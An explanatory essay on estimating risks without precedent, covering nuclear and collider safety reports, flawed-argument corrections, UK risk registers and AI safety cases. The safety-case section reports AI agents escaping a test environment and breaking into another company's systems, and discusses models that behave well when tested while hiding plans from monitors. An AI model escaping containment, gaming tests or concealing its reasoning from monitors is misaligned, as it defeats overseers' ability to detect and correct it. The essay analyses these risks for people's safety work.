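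People have compared extinction from AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, or whether people would lose control of it.

Their point is clearer if the risk is split into stages, as in the precursor calculation for nuclear plants:

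P(extinction) = P(superintelligent AI is built) × P(people lose control, given that it is built) × P(extinction, given that they lose control)

The history of animal extinctions might help a little in estimating the last factor, since it shows what has happened to species that had to share the world with a more capable one. It is almost no help in estimating the first two, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such a class cannot supply the whole probability.

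Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecaster's track record can make up for the lack of a reference class. Forecasters' estimates of this risk differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. The second forecaster greatly exaggerates rare dangers, but he is wrong only about rare events, and by a small amount in absolute terms. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better, using a common scoring method that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and about a trillion using another common method.

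A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think an expert's guess is enough. They accept that past breakthroughs and catastrophes can offer qualitative lessons. They also see a use for forecasts of AI's test results and economic effects, because these are common enough for forecasters to build a track record. For extinction risk, they recommend policies that would help across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

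One reader made a good objection in the comments, that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a confident claim about an event without precedent. If nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify one close to zero either, and a government that decides against restrictions is also acting on a guess.

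The economist James Miller takes the opposite approach in *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026). He divides the danger of an AI catastrophe into thirteen parts and looks for precedents for each, rather than for one past event that resembles the whole. For example, he compares handing power to AI systems with hiring mercenaries. The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families and raised them as soldiers, the Janissaries, who were supposed to depend entirely on the court. The corps later killed a reforming sultan and blocked changes to the army.

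He uses milk in China to illustrate the danger that a system will pursue a measurable target at the expense of its purpose. Buyers tested the milk for nitrogen as a sign of protein, so suppliers added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. The milk passed the test and poisoned infants. He also describes how automation can act faster than its supervisors can respond. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes while staff tried to work out how to stop it. He compares systems that become too important to switch off to banks that governments felt forced to rescue.

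These cases are good evidence against the claim that such failures happen only in science fiction. They are much weaker support for Miller's claim that superintelligent AI poses a significant risk of catastrophe, because he chose them for their bad outcomes. A list of mercenaries who turned on their employers doesn't show how many served loyally. Some details of his own examples are reassuring. For instance, the Janissaries were a disciplined force for generations before they became a threat. Miller agreed in a comment that the essay would have been stronger with examples of successful defences.

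Vivid examples can mislead in another way. The blog post *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* warns that stories are good for conveying a danger but bad for predicting one, because most are too specific to be likely and their chains of causes are too simple. Miller partly avoids this problem by describing thirteen different dangers, any of which might be enough to cause a catastrophe. But the dangers overlap, so they aren't thirteen independent reasons for alarm.

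Historians could turn part of the catalogue into a proper reference class by listing all the rulers who relied on hired forces stronger than their own guards and counting how many lost power to those forces. That would give a failure rate for human soldiers, who want pay, land and status, so someone would still have to judge how much it applies to AI.

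## Safety arguments from theory, and the chance that the theory is wrong

When neither a technology nor anything similar to it has a useful track record, people can sometimes predict its behaviour from theory. Engineers could calculate a spacecraft's path to the Moon before anyone had sent one there, because astronomers had tested Newton's laws on planets and comets for more than two centuries. Such a prediction can still fail if the theory is wrong, if the engineers leave out something that matters in the new case, or if someone makes an arithmetic mistake.

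### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the 1940s, physicists working on the first atomic bombs asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more reactions, the burning could spread around the world.

The physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculations in report LA-602. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the report to 1946, a year after the first bomb test.

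Nuclear burning can spread only if the hot air gains energy faster than it loses it, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates at each temperature. The air gains energy from reactions between nitrogen nuclei and loses it mainly when very hot electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately assumed too high a rate. In their most pessimistic version, any two nuclei that touched would react.

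Even then, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at just over 100 billion degrees, where the air would lose energy about 1.6 times as fast as it gained it. No bomb under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. If a much larger bomb did, electrons would lose more energy by colliding with light inside the fireball, which would widen the margin.

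LA-602 gives a margin of safety but no probability of disaster. A probability appeared in print in 1959, in the novelist Pearl Buck's interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in LA-602 that could have produced this figure. He asked Hans Bethe, another leading physicist on the project, who thought Compton had invented it "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

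Konopinski, Marvin and Teller mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in a more complicated way than they had analysed, and they recommended further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

### A reaction left out

On 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

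*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) traces the error to lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel. The designers understood the relevant physics but left the reactions of lithium-7 out of their model, and those reactions supplied most of the energy. The designers were experts in a mature science, and they knew that a mistake could kill people.

The deliberately pessimistic assumptions in LA-602 protect against underestimating a known reaction, but not necessarily against overlooking one. An error of a factor of two and a half would have exceeded the margin of 1.6. But even with such an error, the bombs of the time could not have heated enough air to 100 billion degrees, so the argument did not depend on that margin alone.

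### The collider reports

A similar worry arose in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Besides vacuum decay, people feared that the collider might make a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet" that would convert it into a different kind of matter. The same fears later arose about the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

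Ordinary matter consists of electrons and two types of quark. Strange matter, which nobody has observed, would also contain a third type. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. If it had a negative charge, it might attract ordinary nuclei, convert them and keep growing. For a strangelet to destroy the Earth this way, strange matter would have to be stable, negatively charged strangelets would have to be able to last, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against these three conditions convincing.

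The safety reports also used an argument that Piet Hut and Martin Rees had first applied to vacuum decay in 1983. The Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of being hit by cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, and some of them carry far more energy than any particle in a collider. If these natural collisions are similar enough to the artificial ones, the Moon's survival is evidence that the collider is safe.

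When a cosmic ray strikes an almost stationary nucleus on the Moon, anything it creates flies onwards and might break up before it can do harm. But collider beams meet head-on, so they could leave a strangelet almost stationary. Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Some of these collisions would produce slow strangelets, which would eventually drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. Dar and colleagues used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to calculate that the chance of RHIC quickly destroying the Earth was below 1 in 50 million over its planned ten years.

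Wit Busza and colleagues, who wrote Brookhaven's own report, based their limits on the Moon's survival. Their limits on the chance of a disaster over the same ten years ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic their assumptions were about how strangelets form and break up.

### Kent's objections

Dar and colleagues wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that the result does not show this. Their limit on the risk, 1 in 50 million over ten years, is 1 in 500 million per year. If the true risk were equal to the limit, a collider that ran for 500 million years would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Busza and colleagues made a similar mistake in the first version of their paper, describing a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They later refined their calculations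 and withdrew the reassurance, saying that they relied on the theoretical arguments instead. By then, as Kent understands it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly because of the first version.

The limits from the Moon's survival are also weaker than they look. They are set at the level of risk where cosmic rays would have created an average of one deadly strangelet during the Moon's lifetime. The Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving that level of risk, so its survival is only weak evidence that the risk is lower. The rule of three uses a 5% chance of survival instead, which would make the limits three times as high.

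These figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it, and the risk may well be zero. Kent argues that anyone who relies on a limit alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. With six billion people alive at the time, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone meant an average of 120 deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance meant 60,000. He doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

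He also compared the limits with British nuclear waste policy, which accepted at most a one in a million chance per year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. The world's population is more than a billion times that number, so a consistent policy would require the yearly risk of killing everyone to be well below 1 in 10^15. If future generations count too, he suggests a limit of 1 in 10^22.

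Some physicists rejected this approach. Alvaro de Rujula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Officials at both laboratories discussed an "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent replies that already facing a bigger unavoidable risk does not normally lead people to accept an avoidable one. He concedes that the benefits of the research might justify a looser standard than his.

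He is right about how to read the limits. His own standard is harder to apply, because no single scientific argument is reliable enough to show that a risk is as low as 1 in 10^15.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

A safety report that puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion gives the risk on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. Ord and colleagues correct for this with a basic rule of probability:

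P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

X is the disaster, A is the claim that the argument is sound, and ¬A is the claim that it is not. The figure in the report is P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound.

Suppose the report's figure for the risk of disaster is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster happened, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been flawed.

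Allowing for the chance that a safety argument is flawed matters most when the calculated risk is tiny and the stakes are enormous. It hardly matters for ordinary risks. If a report puts the risk at 10%, a small chance of a flaw may change the answer by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, spoke of a probability below 1 in 10^40 for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Even if the calculation supports that number, almost all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

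If a risk estimate is moderate, a flaw in the argument behind it could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may also be flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should be taken at face value, the overall risk in the example is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

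### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues estimated the chance of a flaw by looking at how often journals retract papers. In a large medical database, the rate was about 6 in 100,000. Under one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions came from honest mistakes rather than misconduct. Small errors are much more common. Hospitals get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of statistical results.

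These figures are only a rough guide to the reliability of a safety report. Many of the errors in journals were slips in rounding or copying, which would rarely overturn a conclusion. A report on whether a machine could destroy the Earth also gets more checking than an ordinary medical paper. But journals don't retract every flawed paper, and a long argument has many places to go wrong. The strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is far larger than the risk they calculated.

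Ord and colleagues divide the possible failures into those of calculation, model and theory, because different checks catch them. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a failure of calculation, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate of the Earth's age was a failure of theory. He calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion. His theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. Repeating his arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake.

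"Probing the Improbable" also counts the original RHIC safety argument as flawed because it ignored the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct this omission five years after the collider started running, but if Thomas is right, there was nothing to correct because the argument had not left anything out.

### The risk if the argument is wrong

The probability of disaster if the argument fails, P(X|¬A), is the hardest number to estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it. In the example above, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, changing only this number gives:

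| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues take 1,000 expected deaths as an illustrative limit. With 6.5 billion people alive, the overall risk of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They think it would be too bold to assume such a low figure without a separate argument.

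It may not be so bold. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, 17 is prime even if a schoolchild botches the proof. If the case against strangelets contained a mistake, a disaster would still require strange matter to be stable, last with a negative charge and form in a collider. If each of these has a 1 in 20 chance, given the earlier ones, the probability of all three is 1 in 8,000, well below 0.15%. Those numbers are guesses too, so Ord and colleagues are right that a safety report should discuss the question instead of leaving readers to guess.

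The same reasoning answers the complaint that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Nobody knows of any way that it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two possibilities cancel out. The collider reports, by contrast, dealt with specific mechanisms that physicists had proposed. Price adds that the complaint hardly applies to AI, where people claim probabilities that are far from tiny.

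### Independent arguments

A second argument reduces the danger if it can hold when the first one fails. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But if the arguments share an assumption, a flaw in the first may make a flaw in the second more likely. If it raises the chance of a second flaw to 10%, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000.

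In a 2008 paper on black holes at the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano first showed that several physical theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. They then considered what would happen if these theories were wrong. Cosmic rays would have been making such black holes for billions of years, and any that carried an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth, yet the Earth has survived. Only black holes that quickly lost their charge could have passed through harmlessly, and current physics suggests that black holes that didn't evaporate wouldn't lose their charge either.

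Finally, they supposed that this was wrong too. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even uncharged black holes. If such black holes could consume the Earth quickly, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can see very old ones.

The case is strong because each part still applies if the part before it fails. It isn't completely independent of theory, since even the argument from stars needs a theory of how black holes absorb matter. Kent makes the same point about RHIC, where physicists needed theoretical assumptions to derive a limit on the risk from the Moon's survival.

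The LHC has been colliding particles since 2009, with long breaks. By the rule of three, 17 years without a disaster rule out only a constant annual risk above about 18%, so the case for the machine's safety still rests almost entirely on physics and evidence from stars.

### Safety cases

Engineers in dangerous industries often have to make a safety case before they can operate a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It usually starts with a main claim, such as that a reactor will shut down safely after an earthquake. The engineers divide this into smaller claims until they can support each one with a calculation, a test or an inspection. A critic can then see how much of the case depends on each claim.

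*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that companies building the most advanced AI should likewise be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A company would have to show both that its tests found nothing alarming and that they would have revealed a danger. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a policy in which a company promised an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

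OpenAI had already described what such a demonstration might contain in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for achieving good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways as they become more capable.

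OpenAI's guidelines have three parts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, keep it inside a secure test environment, and monitor its actions with a system that can automatically pause the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

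These layers resemble the successive arguments about black holes. If the model turns out to have bad aims, the test environment should contain it, and if it escapes, the monitors should detect it. OpenAI needed the extra layers because its agents had escaped from a test that July. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says the incident showed why the company should not rely on containment alone.

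But the layers can fail together, because a model that recognises when it is being tested could behave well in the tests and also hide its plans from the monitors. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by recommending that developers track whether models recognise tests. They also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score it during training, since a model penalised for revealing bad intentions may learn to conceal them.

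An AI safety case also has much less theory behind it than a collider report. Physicists could rely on laws tested for decades, but no established theory predicts what the next AI model will do. The chance of a serious flaw is therefore probably much higher than 1 in 1,000. But a developer may not need to claim a risk as low as one in a billion for a single training run. Suppose its safety case puts the risk of a serious escape at 1% but has a 10% chance of being flawed. If the risk would be 20% with a flawed case, the overall risk is 0.9% + 2%, or 2.9%. The possible flaw accounts for most of that risk, although it roughly triples the estimate rather than multiplying it by a thousand.

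The people who check a safety case also need to be independent. After the RHIC dispute, Kent recommended that experts with no stake in an experiment join the debate, and that everyone agree on an acceptable risk well in advance. OpenAI's managers have a large stake in its training runs, even if each of them has a veto. In November 2026, the company gave four outside organisations access to some of its internal systems, partly to complement its safety cases. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, one of the four, Apollo Research, will assess the claims that training did not encourage models to work against their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so, among other claims.

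Critics say that this access is too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She is concerned because talking to staff helps assessors find what they have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

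## Risk registers and the harms nobody has listed

Engineers write a safety case for one system, but a government has to prepare for many dangers at once. It usually starts with a risk register, a list of identified risks that officials score for likelihood and impact to set priorities. A danger without precedent may be missing from the register because nobody has thought of it. Even a danger that experts have described can be left out or get a low score because of how officials choose and score risks.

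### How a risk gets onto the UK register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026), the register covers 87 risks, from heatwaves to terrorist attacks, and eight scenarios that link several risks.

According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the government department that handles a subject day to day identifies and assesses the serious risks in it. Panels of experts, each with an independent chair, then review the results.

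The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published part of an older version of the internal method, which describes how departments proposed new risks. A department had to give its reasons and cite original sources. A cross-government committee then considered whether the consequences would differ from those of risks already on the list, and whether the new risk was more likely than similar ones. A new risk generally needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For an attack, it was enough to have credible evidence that someone had the intent and the means, and that the country was vulnerable.

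The department then describes a "reasonable worst case", the worst version of the event that is still plausible. For the next pandemic, officials assume that up to half the population falls ill. They estimate the chance of each worst case happening at least once in the next five years, or in the next two for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. They also score the harm on seven dimensions, including human welfare and the economy, and combine these into one impact score. The likelihood bands below are current, and the examples of impact come from the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

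| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

A pandemic caused by an unknown germ, which planners call "disease X", scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

### Where unprecedented risks drop out

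Under the older method, officials could set a proposed risk aside because "there is not enough evidence to be able to assess it". They placed such risks under review and could return to them later. The method also accepted new research as evidence, so a risk could be listed without a precedent. But risks under review had no score, so an official comparing scores could easily treat them as small.

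The 1 in 100,000 threshold could exclude very large harms. An event that would kill everyone in the UK, almost 70 million people, would cause nearly 700 deaths a year on average if its probability were just below the threshold. An accident with a 5% chance of killing 200 people within five years would cause an average of two deaths a year, but only the accident would clearly meet the threshold. The document also gives 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too small.

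A risk register that covers only a short period can miss the danger from technologies still in development. Suppose nobody can build a certain machine for ten years, but it will then carry a 2% chance of disaster each year. Its chance of causing a disaster is zero over the next five years and about 33% over the next 30. If officials kept updating the register, they would eventually add the machine, but perhaps only after companies had invested heavily in it.

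The reasonable worst case can also be too mild. Under the older method, departments were supposed to base it on information such as intelligence reports, data and historical precedent. In 2017, officials expected an outbreak of a new infectious disease to make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The 2017 register did include a pandemic that could kill as many as 750,000, but the assumed cause was influenza. Officials believed a plan for flu would largely work for other diseases that spread through the air. The inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

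Finally, the scale for deaths stops at 1,000, so an event that kills 1,001 people gets the same score as one that kills everyone in the country. Each step is about five times the last. If the steps continued, the death of the whole population would score 11. Officials also score mainly the harm to the UK, even when a disaster happens abroad.

This scale can reasonably be defended because the register is a tool for planning emergency responses, and a disaster with several thousand deaths may already require everything the emergency services have. A finer scale would not give them more resources. It could, however, change how much a government spends on preventing the very worst events, so the register is a poor guide to that decision.

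### What two reviews changed

In December 2021, a House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, which examined how the government assesses and plans for risk. The committee found that the process was too secretive and dealt poorly with unlikely disasters and slowly developing dangers. The government then assessed all risks over a two-year period, which the committee considered too short. The committee wanted officials to pay more attention to the country's vulnerabilities and proposed a new office for resilience under a chief risk officer.

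The government had also asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its method. The Academy recommended looking further ahead, using several scenarios for a risk instead of one worst case, and examining how risks affect each other. It also recommended giving less weight to likelihood and more to impact and preparedness. This would especially help with unprecedented risks, because their likelihood is the hardest number to estimate.

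The government adopted some of this. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* shows that by the 2022 assessment, officials were judging the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over a five-year period. The charts for individual risks also have lines showing each score's uncertainty, so readers can tell a well-supported low estimate from a poorly supported one. The government has since begun updating its assessments continuously. But five years is still too short for the machine in the example above, and likelihood still determines half of a risk's position on the chart.

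The government also took "chronic" risks, such as climate change, off the main register. These harm a country gradually over years, while "acute" risks are sudden events that need an emergency response. The government now analyses chronic risks separately, arguing that the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for them. That is sensible for a gradual decline in biodiversity, but it means nobody can compare a chronic risk with a flood on the same chart.

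### AI and engineered pathogens on the register

The UK government treats the effects of AI mainly as a chronic risk. Departments also have to consider how AI could worsen the acute risks, and the government's guide gives the example of faster, more automated cyber attacks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* says that seven risks were added to the register in 2026. They include cyber attacks on water infrastructure and police systems, but none of the additions it describes is an AI system acting on its own.

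The events of 2026 are hard to fit into this division. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, the harm was sudden and needed an emergency response. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to prepare the country better for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, as reported in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The government is also considering how to identify and report near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the plans had no timetable and put no obligation on AI developers.

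Engineered pathogens come under several headings. A deliberate release would count as a biological attack, and a germ that spread worldwide could count as disease X. The growth of engineering biology is listed as a chronic risk. The Cabinet Office's entry *Accidental work-related (laboratory) release of a hazardous pathogen* covers accidents at UK laboratories. In the 2025 edition, its likelihood was under 0.2% and its impact score was 2, which corresponds to 9 to 40 deaths.

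That low score applies to one reasonable worst case, so it does not mean that officials think a leak could never cause a pandemic. A leak that started a pandemic would resemble the much more serious entry for disease X. But if each entry leaves out its most extreme version, a very unlikely leak of an exceptionally deadly germ may not affect any score.

### A list that starts from the size of the harm

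The United States took a different approach in 2022, when it passed a law requiring the government to assess threats that could seriously set back or destroy human civilisation in the next 30 years. Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND responded in 2024 with *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which covers asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear war and AI. They concluded that the total risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

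Because the law began with the size of the harm, very unlikely events could stay on the list. For example, the yearly chance that an asteroid causes extinction is about ten thousand times too small to meet the older British threshold. The list also includes AI and nuclear war as possible catastrophes, although RAND's researchers stressed how uncertain the evidence about AI was.

The American assessment is much less useful to a local official deciding how many flood barriers to buy, so a country could reasonably want both kinds of list. RAND's researchers also depended on someone having already named the danger. The law specified most of the hazards, and their report covered its broad category of emerging technologies by assessing AI.

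### Estimating the chance of a new kind of accident

Statisticians have a way to estimate how incomplete a list is. The mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1953, developing an idea from Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes in the Second World War. Let N be the number of events seen so far, and let N₁ be the number of kinds seen exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is then

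P(the next event is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

Suppose a chemical plant has had 20 accidents: eight fires, five leaks, four crane failures, a flood, a dust explosion and a mislabelled delivery. The last three kinds have each happened once, so the chance that the next accident will be of a new kind is about 3 in 20, or 15%.

This works because, if conditions stay the same, the next accident is in nearly the same position as one removed from the records and compared with the other 19. Each fire, leak or crane failure has another like it among the other 19, but the flood, the explosion and the delivery don't. So three of the 20 accidents would have come as a surprise.

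The estimate depends on how finely investigators divide accidents into kinds. If they sort the eight fires by cause, they might find that three began with faulty wiring and the other five each had a different cause. Eight kinds of accident would then have been seen only once, and the estimate would rise to 40%. Neither figure is wrong, since a plant manager choosing fire extinguishers can treat all the fires as one kind, while an engineer trying to prevent them needs the finer list.

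The estimate fails when the technology changes, because it assumes that the next accident will come from the same mix of causes as the earlier ones. If the plant replaces its cranes with robots, the formula still gives 15%, even though robots can fail in ways that cranes could not. The manager could count only accidents after the change, but there may be too few for a useful estimate. The formula gives 100% after one accident and is undefined before the first. It also doesn't measure how severe a new kind of accident would be, which could range from a spilled bucket to the loss of a city.

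### What a list from 1930 would have missed

Another way to test a list of risks is to imagine writing it long ago. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord imagines asking scientists in 1930 which dangers could destroy humanity over the next hundred years. He thinks they would have missed most of the dangers in his book. Physicists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938, and scientists had not yet demonstrated genetic engineering or seriously discussed the risks of AI. A Swedish chemist had suggested in 1896 that burning coal could warm the planet, but few scientists in 1930 saw this as a threat.

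Fiction writers did better at anticipating such harms. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in 1914, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, ends with robots wiping out almost all of humanity. A committee in 1930 could have listed both dangers if it had taken fiction seriously. But it would also have had to consider other fictional dangers, such as a Martian invasion, and it had no good way to tell which stories to believe.

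A list that looks only a few years ahead should miss fewer harms. By 1940, several physicists knew that an atomic bomb might be possible, five years before anyone built one. But a danger can go unnoticed even after a technology is in use. Nuclear weapons had existed for almost 40 years when scientists proposed in the early 1980s that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world.

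The test shows that lists of this kind have been badly incomplete, but not how dangerous the missing items are. Humanity has survived everything that scientists in 1930 failed to foresee. Recently discovered dangers may also look worse than old ones partly because, unlike asteroids, they have no long, quiet record to lower estimates of their risk.

Published estimates for unlisted dangers therefore differ widely. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human causes at about 1 in 30 over the next century. In a 2015 report on threats to civilisation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave "unknown consequences" a chance of 1 in 1,000 over the same period, and neither figure is based on how often such events have happened.

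### When nobody can list the outcomes

Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can make a complete list of what advanced AI might do. They contrast AI with new medicines. A drug may damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, so the main question is how often the drug will cause it. Developers of an AI model cannot anticipate all the ways people will use it, or how it will behave in every setting.

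This goes further than Knightian uncertainty, and it undermines the standard calculation that insurers use for catastrophes. If N(t) events happen in a period t and cause losses Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

The expected total loss is the yearly rate of events multiplied by the average loss per event and the number of years. But nobody can estimate the average loss without some idea of what the events are.

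Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on experience count only the events that have happened. An invented example shows how much they could miss:

| Kind of event | Chance per year | Loss per event | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already observed | 1 in 10 | £1 billion | £100 million |
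| Imagined but not observed | 1 in 100 | £20 billion | £200 million |
| Not yet imagined | 1 in 1,000 | £1 trillion | £1 billion |

The true average loss is £1.3 billion a year, but an analyst who counted only observed events would put it at £100 million. A 20-year record would have about an 80% chance of containing neither of the rarer kinds of event, so the analyst would probably see no sign of the mistake.

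The UK risk register relies partly on experience. Officials added "digital resilience failure" to the 2026 edition because of a worldwide IT failure in July 2024, and changed the worst case for a pandemic after Covid-19. They are right to learn from such events, but a register that grows mainly in this way will leave out most new kinds of harm until after they have happened.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a process, which they call dark speculation, for identifying dangers that nobody has yet imagined. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and insurance experts then estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner and the wind speed.

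A vivid story can seem more likely than it is. Ten invented catastrophes that each cost £1 trillion would add £10 billion a year to the total in the example if the insurers gave each a 1 in 1,000 chance. Carpenter and colleagues therefore recommend that the people who write the stories and the people who price them work independently. They also expect the process to reduce some fears, because a detailed story may turn out to require very unlikely steps. That is plausible, but the insurers would still have no past cases to check their prices against.

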